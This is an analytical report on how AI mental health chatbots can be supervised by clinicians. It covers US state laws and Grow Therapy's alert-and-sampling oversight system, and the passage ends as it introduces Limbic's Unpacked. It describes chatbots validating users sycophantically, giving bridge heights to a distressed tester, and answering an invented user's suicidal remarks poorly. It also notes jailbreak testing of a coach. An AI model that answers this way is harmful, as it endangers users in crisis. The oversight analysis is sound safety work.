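# Professional supervision of AI mental health tools: whether it can be required, and how risk should set its intensity

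## What it means for a professional to supervise an AI mental health tool

AI mental health tools are programs that talk with people about their distress, or that screen, advise or treat them based on what they write. Many now run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which generate text from patterns in large amounts of existing text. Professional supervision of such a tool means that a qualified professional (someone licensed or registered to provide mental health care, such as a psychologist, psychiatrist, clinical social worker or counsellor) watches some part of what the tool does and has some power to correct it. Some lawmakers, clinicians and developers want to make this compulsory, but they mean different things by it. For some, it means a clinician approves each message, while for others a clinician reads a few conversations in a hundred and responds to alarms.

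The usual phrase, "human in the loop", has more than one meaning. *AI and Mental Health Care*, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection of experts' answers to policy questions, describes the human in the loop of an AI therapy as a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors whether it works and manages adverse events. A clinician could do all of that without reading any message on the day the tool sent it. In a stricter sense, the phrase means a professional who checks every output. "Human on the loop", or supervision by exception, is a looser arrangement in which the AI converses on its own while professionals answer alerts, review selected conversations and adjust the system.

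### Four kinds of tool

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are not sold as mental health products, but people use them for support. The Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* notes that they run without oversight from licensed professionals. The company behind such a chatbot normally has no clinical record of the user and no clinician to call.

Wellness apps are sold for stress, mood or "coaching", often by subscription, and their makers generally don't claim to treat a disorder. The company at least knows why its customers use the app and could employ professionals to watch over them. Many of these apps are autonomous tools, meaning no professional follows the individual user.

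Other tools are used as part of a clinic's care. They handle intake questionnaires, sort patients by urgency or set exercises between sessions. The treating clinician is often already there to supervise these tools, and is responsible for the patient whatever the software does.

A tool is a medical device if its maker claims that it diagnoses or treats a disorder. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can then demand evidence and attach conditions.

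These categories are distinguished by the maker's claim and the setting, and one language model can underlie all four. The boundaries also change. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) reports that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration now holds that a general-purpose system used for a medical purpose may count as a medical device. Its developer would then have to block health uses or show that they are safe.

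### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary considerably with the population and the question. In February 2026, 10% of US adults ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In the same survey, the share ranged from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

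Younger people report more use. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, in which 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once and 27% had done so within the past month. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) covers only adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them use it for mental health support, as do almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

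British estimates of how many teenagers use AI chatbots for mental health support differ widely. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) gives a figure of nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England. The Independent's *One in four teens turning to AI chatbots for mental health support* gives 25% of 13- to 16-year-olds in England and Wales over the past year, from a study of 11,000 children by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity. Behaviour is unlikely to differ eightfold between such similar populations. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in wording, sampling or the period covered, and neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

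Secrecy and severity matter more for supervision than the totals. RAND found that 63% of the young people who used chatbots this way had told nobody, and a treating clinician cannot oversee use they don't know about. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to figures OpenAI published in autumn 2025, about 1.2 million users a week share thoughts of suicide with ChatGPT. Mind (2026), a British mental health charity, had received no safeguarding concerns about AI before this year. Since January, they have made up nearly 10% of all concerns reported to it, though some of that rise may come from people learning to ask about AI.

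### How supervision of human therapists works

Proposals for supervising AI borrow from the clinical supervision of human therapists, in which an experienced practitioner meets a therapist regularly, reviews their cases and is partly responsible for what happens. The rules are unusually explicit in NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018), since revised, calls for at least one hour of individual supervision a week for clinical staff, including temporary staff. Part-time staff may have shorter meetings but not less frequent ones, so that supervisors can review cases in time. Supervisors review risk for every patient, not only those the therapist chooses to bring up. They observe sessions, read notes or listen to recordings to give feedback on technique.

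Escalation (passing someone to a person or service better able to help) goes through the same meetings. Under Norwich Medical School's *IAPT supervision guidance* (IAPT is the programme's former name), practitioners who deliver the programme's briefer treatments discuss every decision to step up treatment, discharge a patient or refer them on. Accountability is also explicit, at least for trainees. University of Sheffield guidance gives the supervisor in the service clinical responsibility for all of a trainee's cases.

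Williams and colleagues argue that AI needs the same things: a regular schedule, an accountable person, documentation and a route for escalation. They reason that a model's behaviour can drift in use, however well its developer trained it. The comparison holds so far, and software is even easier to supervise in one respect. It can keep a complete transcript of every session, while a therapist's supervisor often has only the therapist's own account.

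It holds less well on the question of how much checking is normal. Williams and colleagues call clinical supervision "universally applied". Robert Levenson, a contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, writes that few therapists have their work double-checked once formal training ends. Both descriptions have something behind them. The NHS programme supervises everyone, while the guidelines that the American Psychological Association (2025) approved in August of that year concern students in training. But even the NHS arrangement is mostly a weekly conversation about cases. Nobody approves a therapist's sentences before the patient hears them. A rule that a clinician must approve every AI message would therefore not extend the human standard to machines; it would create a far stricter one, and it needs a justification of its own. (There may be one: a newly licensed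 therapist has passed examinations and supervised practice that no chatbot has.)

A therapist can act on a supervisor's criticism the next day, but the same criticism won't change a chatbot until someone with access edits its instructions, filters or underlying model. A clinician whose employer rents the tool will often have no such access, while the developer can release an update that changes the tool's behaviour for every user overnight. A supervisor who loses confidence in a therapist can take them off one caseload, but withdrawing a chatbot may mean shutting down a service for thousands of people.

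NHS England is confident that services without effective supervision will see poor clinical outcomes, but research showing that supervising human practitioners improves patients' results is much more limited than that confidence suggests. Comparing AI tools with human practice can therefore support the case for having a supervisor, but it cannot show that the supervisor will help.

### The forms of supervision

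The intensity of supervision depends on how much of a tool's activity a professional sees, how soon they see it, and what power they have to change or stop it. The main forms of supervision follow, roughly from most to least intense.

| Form | What the professional sees | How soon | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before delivery | Every draft reply | Before the user sees it | The reply itself, which they can pass, rewrite or block |
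| Live monitoring | Conversations in progress, often several at once | Seconds to minutes | The rest of the conversation, by joining it or taking over |
| Review of every conversation afterwards | Each full transcript | Hours to days | Follow-up with the user, and the tool's later behaviour |
| Alerts | Conversations that an automated detector flags | Minutes if someone is on duty, otherwise the next shift | The response to that user, including a call or a crisis referral |
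| Sampled review | A share of past conversations, picked at random, by automated score or both | Days to weeks | Instructions, filters and alert settings; sometimes follow-up |
| Periodic audit | Overall statistics, test results, incident records and procedures | Months | The system for all users, up to withdrawal |

The word "roughly" is needed because the three parts can conflict. For example, a professional who reads every transcript the next morning sees everything but sees it late, while one who answers alerts sees very little but may see it within minutes.

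The differences are easier to see in an invented conversation. A woman of 26 opens a wellness app at 10.05 on a Tuesday evening and asks for help getting to sleep before an early shift. The tool offers a breathing exercise. At 10.20 she writes that she has missed three shifts this month and expects to lose her job. The tool replies sympathetically and suggests making a list. At 10.41 she writes that her sister would have an easier life without her. The tool replies that this is an understandable feeling and offers the breathing exercise again. This reply is a failure, because a competent clinician would have asked directly whether she was thinking about suicide. At 10.58 she mentions that she has been counting her sleeping tablets. The tool displays a crisis line number, and at 11.04 she closes the app.

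A professional who approves drafts could stop the 10.41 reply and ask the question instead. But they would have to be working at that hour, and the woman would have had to wait for approval of every reply, even the breathing exercise. Someone monitoring live could see the poor reply go out and join a minute later, if they were watching this conversation rather than the nine others on their screen. A reviewer who reads every transcript afterwards would understand the whole evening by Wednesday morning, but by then she would have spent the night alone with the tablets.

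How well alerts work depends almost entirely on what triggers them. A detector triggered by mentions of tablets sends an alert at 10.58, which leaves six minutes. One triggered by indirect remarks sends it at 10.41, but also sends alerts about many people who are only tired and fed up with their families. If nobody reads the alert inbox at night, the system amounts to the Wednesday morning review with fewer transcripts to read.

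If reviewers read a random 5% of conversations, the chance that anyone ever reads this one is 1 in 20. If she has ten such evenings, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and that might happen weeks later. Sampling by automated score would make review more likely if the score picks up remarks like the one about her sister. An audit might reveal that the tool regularly fails to ask about suicide after such remarks, and lead the developer to fix it. That could protect more people than any single intervention, but it wouldn't help her that night. Reviewers who read one evening at a time might also miss that a user is gradually becoming dependent on the tool, which Williams and colleagues want oversight to track as well.

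### Four tests of a practical requirement

Supervision must first be able to catch harm. In the example, the supervisor must notice that the 10.41 reply is wrong although it is warm and well written, and must still notice such errors on the two-hundredth transcript of the day. Levenson lists fatigue and wandering attention among the flaws of humans in the loop. Users' ratings are a poor substitute for supervision. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had sought advice from chatbots found it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may be because chatbots tend to flatter users.

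Supervision also requires acting in time on what the reviewer notices. A reviewer who spots the danger at 10.42 needs a way to reach the woman, which is difficult if the app holds only an email address. They also need the authority to interrupt the tool, and a service willing to take her that night.

Somebody must staff and pay for supervision. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers behind Therabot, a therapy chatbot whose trial included human monitoring, tells the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that oversight is necessary for now and that its main drawback is its cost. If professionals spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's figure, the reading alone would take 200,000 hours a week, which would occupy more than 6,600 people working 30 hours each.

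Finally, an outsider must be able to check that the supervision happens. Jacobson suggests mandatory reporting and periodic audits, and a dispute in California suggests why goodwill is not enough. The National Union of Healthcare Workers complained to state regulators about an online screening tool at Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider, which returns care recommendations as soon as a patient finishes a questionnaire. Because the recommendations arrive so quickly, the union argues that a licensed professional is probably not reading the answers. Its policy director calls the tool a black box in the Los Angeles Times report. Kaiser told reporters that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. A log of who opened each patient's answers, and when, would let a regulator check whether professionals are reviewing them instead of guessing from the speed.

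## The view that a licensed professional must approve or be present

The strictest position is that only a qualified professional may provide therapy, whatever software they use. Under this view, a chatbot may help with notes and scheduling but may not hold a therapeutic conversation on its own, and any treatment plan it drafts takes effect only once the professional approves it. Six US states have enacted some version of this rule since 2025. California's legislature also passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

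### The argument for it

States license therapists because bad therapy can do serious harm. Kuhn (2026), in *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 2082*, the bill that became Maine's law, appeals to consistency by asking why a state should license professionals at all if it will let anything provide therapy. Nevada already barred unlicensed people from practising as psychologists or counsellors. Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) extends this restriction to software by barring companies from offering a system specifically programmed to provide a service that would be professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person".

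One objection is that self-help books also give mental health advice, and nobody licenses them. Illinois, Nevada and Rhode Island all exempt self-help materials. But unlike a book, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot responds to one particular person and can give a bad answer when it would do the most harm.

Licensing also gives patients someone to hold to account. A board can investigate a therapist, discipline them or take away their licence, but chatbots are not licensed. Kuhn's bill therefore places the AI rules under each profession's existing board, and a clinician who uses AI for records keeps full responsibility for what it produces. This accountability is a good argument for having a named professional, but a weaker one for having that professional approve each message, which the NHS does not ask its supervisors to do.

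Users are badly placed to judge the quality of what they get. In Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*, Bob Morgan, who sponsored the law, says a therapist told him about a chatbot that told a person with an addiction to take more drugs. Kuhn cites a test in which researchers told a therapy chatbot that they had just lost their job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. It gave them the heights. These examples can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a reply can answer the question and still be dangerous. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association (APA) gives a commercial reason for distrust, telling Marketplace that companion platforms keep visitors by validating them, which she calls "the antithesis of therapy".

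The APA also warns that chatbots are not a safe or effective replacement for therapy, according to the Los Angeles Times, which notes that trained clinicians look for cues in tone of voice, eye contact and body language. Those cues are a reason for the professional to be present, but they give little reason to require approval of drafts, because a clinician who reviews drafts has only the same text as the chatbot.

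The hardest objection concerns people who have no therapist. Kuhn concedes that some people use these apps because they can't find or afford a therapist, or because theirs is unavailable in the middle of the night. She answers that a person in crisis at that hour would do better to call 988, the US crisis line. That is sensible advice for a crisis, but it doesn't help someone who has waited two months for a first appointment and isn't in danger. She allows that safe apps "overseen by human clinicians" may exist one day, but says none does yet.

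### Who holds the view

Professional bodies have done much of the lobbying. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV) says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it led the push for that state's law. In Illinois, Morgan began work on the issue after a group of social workers asked him to look into therapy bots. California Legislature's *Mental health professionals* lists four organisations as the source of that state's bill, SB 903: the associations of marriage and family therapists, psychologists and behavioural health providers, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Some regulators agree, including Lunner, a deputy commissioner in Maine's licensing department, who testified for Maine's bill on behalf of the department and the state boards of medicine and nursing.

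Some of these supporters have jobs at stake. The Los Angeles Times reports that SB 903's author, Senator Steve Padilla, and its supporters wanted to stop AI from displacing licensed professionals, in addition to protecting patients. For now, both aims support requiring a professional's involvement. If a lightly supervised chatbot turned out to help patients as much as a therapist does, the safety argument would weaken but the employment argument would not. Lawmakers should therefore weigh the two arguments separately.

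The professions are not unanimous, either. Rick Barnett, who chairs the legislative committee of the Vermont Psychological Association, had concerns about his state's bill but did not oppose it outright, according to New England Psychologist's *Bills to regulate AI ‘therapy’ may miss the mark*. Wright told Marketplace that she can see a future for chatbots that experts help to create and test rigorously, with "humans monitoring the interactions". Monitoring is a looser standard than approval or presence, and she also wants federal regulation. She points out that bans like Illinois's do not deal with people who turn to ChatGPT or Character.AI, whose makers state in the fine print that they are not therapy.

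### What seven states require

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has served as a model for other states, and California's bill borrowed its name. The act bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may generate recommendations and treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

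The Illinois act also forbids professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", and National Law Review (2026) notes that this ban has no exception for review and approval. Taken literally, it may prevent an Illinois therapist from using software that scans patients' messages for suicidal thinking and alerts the therapist, because such software detects a mental state.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) is much more permissive towards clinicians. It allows AI to communicate therapeutically with a patient if a professional has already agreed to treat that patient and the patient consents. The professional must keep "reasonable therapeutic oversight" of the patient's use, but need not be present or read everything, and is not responsible for the vendor's design or outputs. Some supporters seem to have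 expected a stricter law. The General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the head of one family services organisation praised the bill for restricting AI from communicating therapeutically, though she may have been describing an earlier draft.

Maine follows Illinois closely. Professionals there must take full responsibility for all the AI's interactions and outputs, according to *Maine*, a summary by the law firm Orrick. The stated purpose of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) is to ensure that professionals deliver mental health services and that AI systems do not do so "independently". Companies in Vermont may not offer or advertise such services through AI alone, according to PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules* (2026).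 Tennessee, which went least far, bars AI from posing as a qualified mental health professional and, according to AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026* (2026), lets individuals sue over violations.

| State | What a professional may use AI for | Therapeutic conversation by AI | What companies may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Administration and records; recommendations and treatment plans with review and approval | Forbidden | Offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts |
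| Nevada | Administration only, with an independent accuracy check of billing records and session notes | Forbidden | Offer AI specifically programmed to deliver mental health care, or claim that AI can deliver it |
| Colorado | Administration and records with review of outputs; recommendations and treatment plans with review and approval | Allowed only while professional, AI and client interact in real time | Present AI as psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed professional |
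| Maine | Administration and records; recommendations and treatment plans with review and approval | Forbidden | Offer AI therapy that no licensed professional provides |
| Rhode Island | Administration and records; AI may not determine recommendations or treatment plans | Allowed in an established treatment relationship, with consent and reasonable oversight | Offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts |
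| Vermont | Work that leaves a professional delivering the service | Not independently | Offer mental health services through AI alone |
| Tennessee | No rule | No rule | Present AI as a qualified mental health professional |

The exemptions vary just as much. Rhode Island's act doesn't apply to tools the FDA has reviewed and cleared. Maine exempts AI used in approved research or authorised by the federal health department or its Medicare and Medicaid agency. Illinois has neither exemption, so a therapist in Chicago could be fined up to $10,000 for letting an FDA-cleared product treat patients by itself, which the product could lawfully do in Providence. Utah allows companies to offer mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI.

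### Colorado's act in detail

Colorado comes closest to specifying what supervision means in practice. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (HB 26-1195, 2026), which took effect on 12 August 2026, sets three levels of involvement for the professional.

The lowest level covers administrative support, such as billing and appointment reminders, and supplementary support, such as therapy notes, intake questionnaires and mood tracking. A professional may use AI for these if they remain responsible for reviewing "any outputs". According to a separate article in the National Law Review (2026), this means they are responsible for reviewing all outputs. Taken literally, that requires the same review for an appointment reminder as for an AI summary of a patient's answers about self-harm. The act sets no deadline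 for the review and doesn't define how thorough it must be, so a clinic could skim a week's outputs at once and plausibly claim to comply.

The professional must review and approve therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans. This takes fairly little time, since a clinician can read a plan in minutes and patients don't need a new one every day. The check also happens before a decision that may shape months of care.

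The act regulates therapeutic communication most strictly. This includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, if done in a clinical or professional setting and if it amounts to psychotherapy. AI may do this only during "synchronous, real-time interaction" between the professional, the AI and the client. The act defines "synchronous" as simultaneous interaction with active participation between client and professional, and it expressly excludes review afterwards. So a therapist who read every transcript the next morning would still break the law. A therapist who silently watched ten live conversations probably would too, because watching is hard to describe as active participation. Under this rule, an hour of AI conversation takes up an hour of a professional's time, so the tool might improve the session but wouldn't let the therapist see more patients.

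The act's broad exceptions cover self-help, coaching, journaling, breathing exercises, mood monitoring and other wellness tools, provided they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Professionals may recommend such tools to their clients. The list also includes "safety planning", which is strange to find beside guided meditation because in clinical practice it usually means working out with a suicidal patient what they will do when the urge returns.

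A separate exception applies to products whose intended use includes delivering behavioural health interventions, if the FDA has authorised, approved or cleared them or has chosen not to enforce its rules on them. But these products must meet the same two conditions. The first excludes products that treat a disorder, which removes much of the exception's value because companies usually seek FDA authorisation in order to claim that their products do so. The exception therefore covers mostly low-risk software. A chatbot with good trial evidence and FDA clearance for treating depression would still need a professional in the conversation, although an untested "coach" with the right disclaimer would not.

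The act also restricts companies much less than its publicity suggests. The bill that the Colorado General Assembly (2026) first considered would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The enacted text has no such ban. It forbids misleading presentation, such as a claim that the AI provides psychotherapy or that its output is equivalent to a licensed person's. Yet in EIN Presswire's *Law to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Goes into Effect* (2026), a release from the sponsors, Representative Gretchen Rydin says that the law requires a licensed human to administer all psychotherapy. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) likewise describes a prohibition on AI therapy chatbots. Both descriptions are broader than the text, which restricts what professionals do with AI and what companies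 say about it. From January 2027, a companion law will also stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy.

The woman described earlier told a wellness app at 10.41 one evening that her sister would have an easier life without her. If the app makes no claim to treat disorders and carries the disclaimer, Colorado never requires a professional to see that message. If her therapist's clinic had run the chatbot as part of her treatment, the therapist would have had to take part in the conversation as it happened, or the clinic could not have offered the chatbot that night. The second rule would have protected her better than the first if the therapist had been awake to take part.

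### California's SB 903

Senator Steve Padilla's office promoted SB 903 with the line that AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*, the final bill barred anyone from offering or advertising therapy provided by a companion chatbot. It limited professionals to administrative and supplementary uses of AI, except that AI could make therapeutic decisions with a licensed professional's "review and approval" if the professional used it in a clinically appropriate way. Providers would also have needed a patient's permission before using AI to record sessions or triage patients by need and urgency.

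Most of the dispute was over triage. The union wanted the bill to cover it because intake and screening are where providers have adopted AI fastest, its policy director, Benjamin Eichert, told the Los Angeles Times. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, who heads the California Behavioral Health Association, told lawmakers that chatbots without safeguards can give inaccurate information or mishandle a crisis. The technology trade group TechNet objected to putting "a clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster, when every county in the state is short of behavioural health workers. Senator Steve Padilla, who backed the bill, also acknowledged the shortage; his office's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers.

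Both sides have a point about screening. If software wrongly sends a depressed patient to a self-help page, a professional may never see that patient and notice the error. But requiring a psychologist to approve the total on a standard questionnaire delays the result and adds very little. A narrower clause could have required approval only when a tool turns a patient away or steers them to less intensive care, since mistakes there do the most harm.

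The legislature passed SB 903 at the end of August, by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The National Law Review reports that he considered the bill too broad even with the review-and-approval clause. He objected that it would restrict the tools available to clinicians and require a professional's direct sign-off even for "routine screening determinations". He agreed that AI in health care needs guardrails and invited a narrower bill.

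These objections concern clinicians' tools, not the ban on companies' therapy chatbots. A new bill could probably keep that ban and exempt routine screening, but the union would then lose the part that mattered most to its campaign. Padilla has said he will reintroduce the legislation. The 2027–28 session convenes on 7 December 2026, and the National Law Review expects a bill soon afterwards.

Despite Newsom's veto, California will have a rule from 1 January 2027, when AB 1979 takes effect. It bars health facilities from letting AI do a licensed professional's job independently, though the National Law Review notes limited exceptions. The law applies across health care, so a hospital could not simply hand its therapy sessions to a chatbot. How much the law restricts will depend largely on what "independently" means. A facility whose clinicians reviewed a sample of conversations might argue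 that its AI was not acting independently, but a patient's lawyer might well disagree. A company that sells a chatbot directly to consumers is generally not a health facility, so the law seems unlikely to cover it.

### Whether these laws follow risk

Kuhn calls Maine's approach "risk-based". Her bill ranks tasks by risk, with scheduling low, record-keeping in the middle and therapy highest, and the rules get stricter at each step. Illinois and Colorado sort tasks in much the same way. All three base their rules on the risk of the task, so the same rule applies to a man with mild exam nerves and a man who attempted suicide last month if the AI does the same thing for both.

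The statutes of Illinois, Nevada, Colorado and Rhode Island do not vary the required supervision by a patient's diagnosis, severity of illness or history. Nevada comes closest to singling out a group, by separately banning public schools from using AI to perform counsellors' mental health duties. Illinois sets its fines partly by the degree of harm, but this does not change how much supervision it requires.

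Rhode Island's "reasonable therapeutic oversight" is a more flexible standard. What is reasonable depends on the patient's condition, so a therapist could read conversations monthly for a stable patient and daily for one who has just left hospital. If a client discloses that they use AI software on their own initiative, the act also makes the professional responsible for monitoring the client's safety and intervening when necessary. That duty depends on disclosure, and in RAND's survey most young people who asked chatbots for help had told nobody. Therapists also have to guess what a court or licensing board would later find reasonable.

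The other laws can regulate lower-risk tools more strictly than higher-risk ones. A clinic usually knows its patients and can call them, yet in most of these states its chatbot faces the tightest limits. A consumer app often doesn't know its users and can't call them, but in Colorado it needs little more than a disclaimer. Defenders can fairly reply that clinics tend to see sicker people, and that patients trust a tool more when their therapist gives it to them. Those reasons justify strict rules for clinics, but not such loose rules for consumer apps.

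A single rule for all users does have a practical advantage, because a clinic can apply it without knowing who is in danger. Any rule that lets professionals be less involved with low-risk users requires someone to identify those users first. The woman with the sleeping tablets opened her conversation by asking for help getting to sleep, which might not have shown that she was at risk.

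## The view that clinicians should supervise through alerts and samples

Supervision by exception uses software to check every conversation as it happens, so no one has to decide in advance which users are in danger. Supporters also think it uses scarce clinical time better than approving each reply. Most conversations with a coaching tool are uneventful, so a clinician who reads all of them will spend most of the day on routine material such as breathing exercises.

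Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) argue in detail for this approach in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*. They draw on the experience of Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians and offers an AI coach for use between appointments. They argue that a coach is of little use late at night if it must wait for a therapist's approval. They add that a tool's mistakes become rarer as it improves, so the reviewer ends up watching for something that hardly ever happens. In the vigilance research they cite, people struggled to stay alert to rare events for more than half an hour. They conclude that a clinician who must read hundreds of conversations may miss the few that matter.

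This is a good argument against reading everything, but it also applies to parts of the proposed system. A clinician who reads a random sample of mostly good conversations does the same dull task for less time. The argument is also weak against Colorado's rule that a therapist must take part in any therapeutic conversation with an AI, because a therapist who takes part is not passively watching. The objection to that rule is how much of therapists' time it takes.

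### How Grow Therapy's system works

In the first stage, before release, clinical psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which let it help clients reflect, practise skills and prepare for their next session. It may not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through a trauma or handle a crisis. In those cases it refers the client to their therapist or to other help.

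The company then tests the coach on simulated clients whose problems emerge over several messages. One asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more of their medication than prescribed. A separate language model scores how the coach handles each conversation against a rubric that clinicians wrote, and staff compare a sample of those scores with human ratings. Testers and an outside security firm also try to trick the coach into abandoning its rules. If a new version passes, the company runs it live alongside the current one to compare them.

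The second stage runs during every conversation. Each client message goes to two models at once. One writes the coach's reply, while the other checks for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is low, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests sources of support. If it is high, the system pauses the conversation, displays the 988 crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations at any time and switch the coach off for one client or all of them.

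The woman with the sleeping tablets would have been better off with this coach, provided the second model recognised what she meant. Her remark about her sister at 10.41 might have led the coach to ask whether she was safe, and her mention of the tablets at 10.58 should have paused the conversation and alerted her therapist. But her therapist might well have been asleep, and until someone opened the alert, she would have had a phone number to call but no replies from the coach. Scult and colleagues do not report how quickly therapists open these alerts.

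A client whose coach has stopped replying can open ChatGPT instead. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that in their experience clients see the benefits of a supervised tool. They give no figures on what clients do after the coach stops replying.

The second model is also limited because it checks only the client's messages for danger. A bad reply to an ordinary message can therefore reach the client, and would have to be caught afterwards in the third stage.

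In that third stage, another model scores every finished conversation for empathy, safety, clinical appropriateness and effectiveness. Licensed psychologists and social workers then read a subset, giving priority to conversations that set off the safety system and reading low-scoring and unusually long ones at a higher rate than the rest. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline for judging the automated scores. They bring their findings to regular meetings with the engineers, who adjust the coach's instructions, the alert thresholds or the scoring.

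### Two corrections that came from clinicians

Reviewers noticed that the safety system was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources and interrupting their conversations. The error is understandable, because a panic attack can feel like dying and people describe it that way. The company adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues say later checks found fewer false alarms and no loss of true alarms, but they don't publish the rates.

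The other correction concerned sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree too readily with its user. When clients complained about other people, the coach took their side instead of helping them think about their own part in the dispute. The reviewers traced this partly to the coach's memory. Over a long exchange, the coach accumulated the client's version of events and increasingly echoed their feelings. The company gave the model less of the earlier conversation and reports a measurable improvement, but doesn't give its size. The problem could have affected many people, because Grow Therapy (2026) says that 20% of all conversations with the coach are about relationships.

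The sycophancy case is good evidence for this kind of supervision. A therapist who approved replies one at a time might have passed most of them, because supporting a client in a quarrel seems kind. The pattern is easier to see across many conversations, and once the company had found it, one change to the software could correct it for every client.

The panic case suggests a weakness, though. False alarms are easy to find because they appear among the safety events, which clinicians read first. A missed crisis is in an unflagged conversation, which a clinician will read only if it scored badly, ran unusually long or fell in the random sample. Reviewers will therefore tend to find more evidence that the system is too sensitive than that it is not sensitive enough. If the company raises its thresholds each time, the system could raise fewer alerts but miss more people in crisis. A random sample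 large enough to reveal those misses would guard against this, but Scult and colleagues do not say how large theirs is.

### What Grow's figures can support

The system covered 352,649 conversations over about ten months. Reviewers judged conversations flagged by the automated scoring to be poor about four times as often as unflagged ones. A clinician with limited time will therefore find more poor conversations by reviewing the flagged ones.

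The scoring could still miss most of the poor conversations. Suppose it flags 100 conversations out of 1,000, and reviewers would rate 8% of those as poor, compared with 2% of the other 900. There would then be 8 poor conversations in the flagged group and 18 in the rest, so a clinician who read only the flagged ones would miss more than two-thirds of the poor conversations. That proportion depends only on the fourfold ratio between the two rates and the share of conversations flagged. At the same ratio, the scoring would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to catch half of the poor ones, or about 70,000 transcripts over Grow's ten months.

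Scult and colleagues say that their scoring captures "a substantial proportion" of quality concerns, but they do not report what share of conversations it flags or how often flagged or unflagged conversations are poor. They also do not report how many people came to harm, how many crises the safety system missed or how many hours the reviewers worked. So a regulator could copy the design but could not work out from the paper how many clinicians to require.

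Grow Therapy published one figure for its safety system in the April 2026 release announcing the coach. It said that, in quality review, the system had correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns "in relevant conversations". The release does not explain how reviewers chose those conversations. If they were mainly ones the system had already flagged, the figure is almost no guide to how many crises it missed. A 99% rate in a large random sample would be impressive, but then it is odd that the later paper does not repeat it.

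Scult and colleagues also report that 61.9% of conversations ended with the client using more positive or hopeful language, and that 64.9% ended with more motivation or readiness to act. An automated scorer produced these figures, and there was no comparison group. A client might also sound more hopeful at the end because the coach had agreed with everything they said, so the percentages could have been high even when sycophancy was at its worst.

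The published account includes no independent check of these results. Three of the five authors, including the lead author, work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. The adviser, Ethan Goh, also sits on the panel that the company set up to provide independent accountability. The authors declare these ties, which don't make the findings false. But the missing rates matter because a company has more reason to publish the two problems it fixed than any it could not fix.

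The coach's users are also unusual because each already has a therapist who can receive alerts and read what they write. Someone who turns to a chatbot because nobody will find out, as many of the young people in RAND's survey may have done, might not use a tool that lets their therapist read their messages. Grow's results therefore provide little evidence about how alerts would work in a consumer app that has no therapist to receive them.

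### Limbic's Unpacked

Grow's coach supplements treatment by a human therapist. In Unpacked, a service from the company Limbic that began on 27 August 2026, an AI voice agent conducts the treatment. The agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on habits of thought and behaviour, to people with depression or anxiety. These patients are on Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

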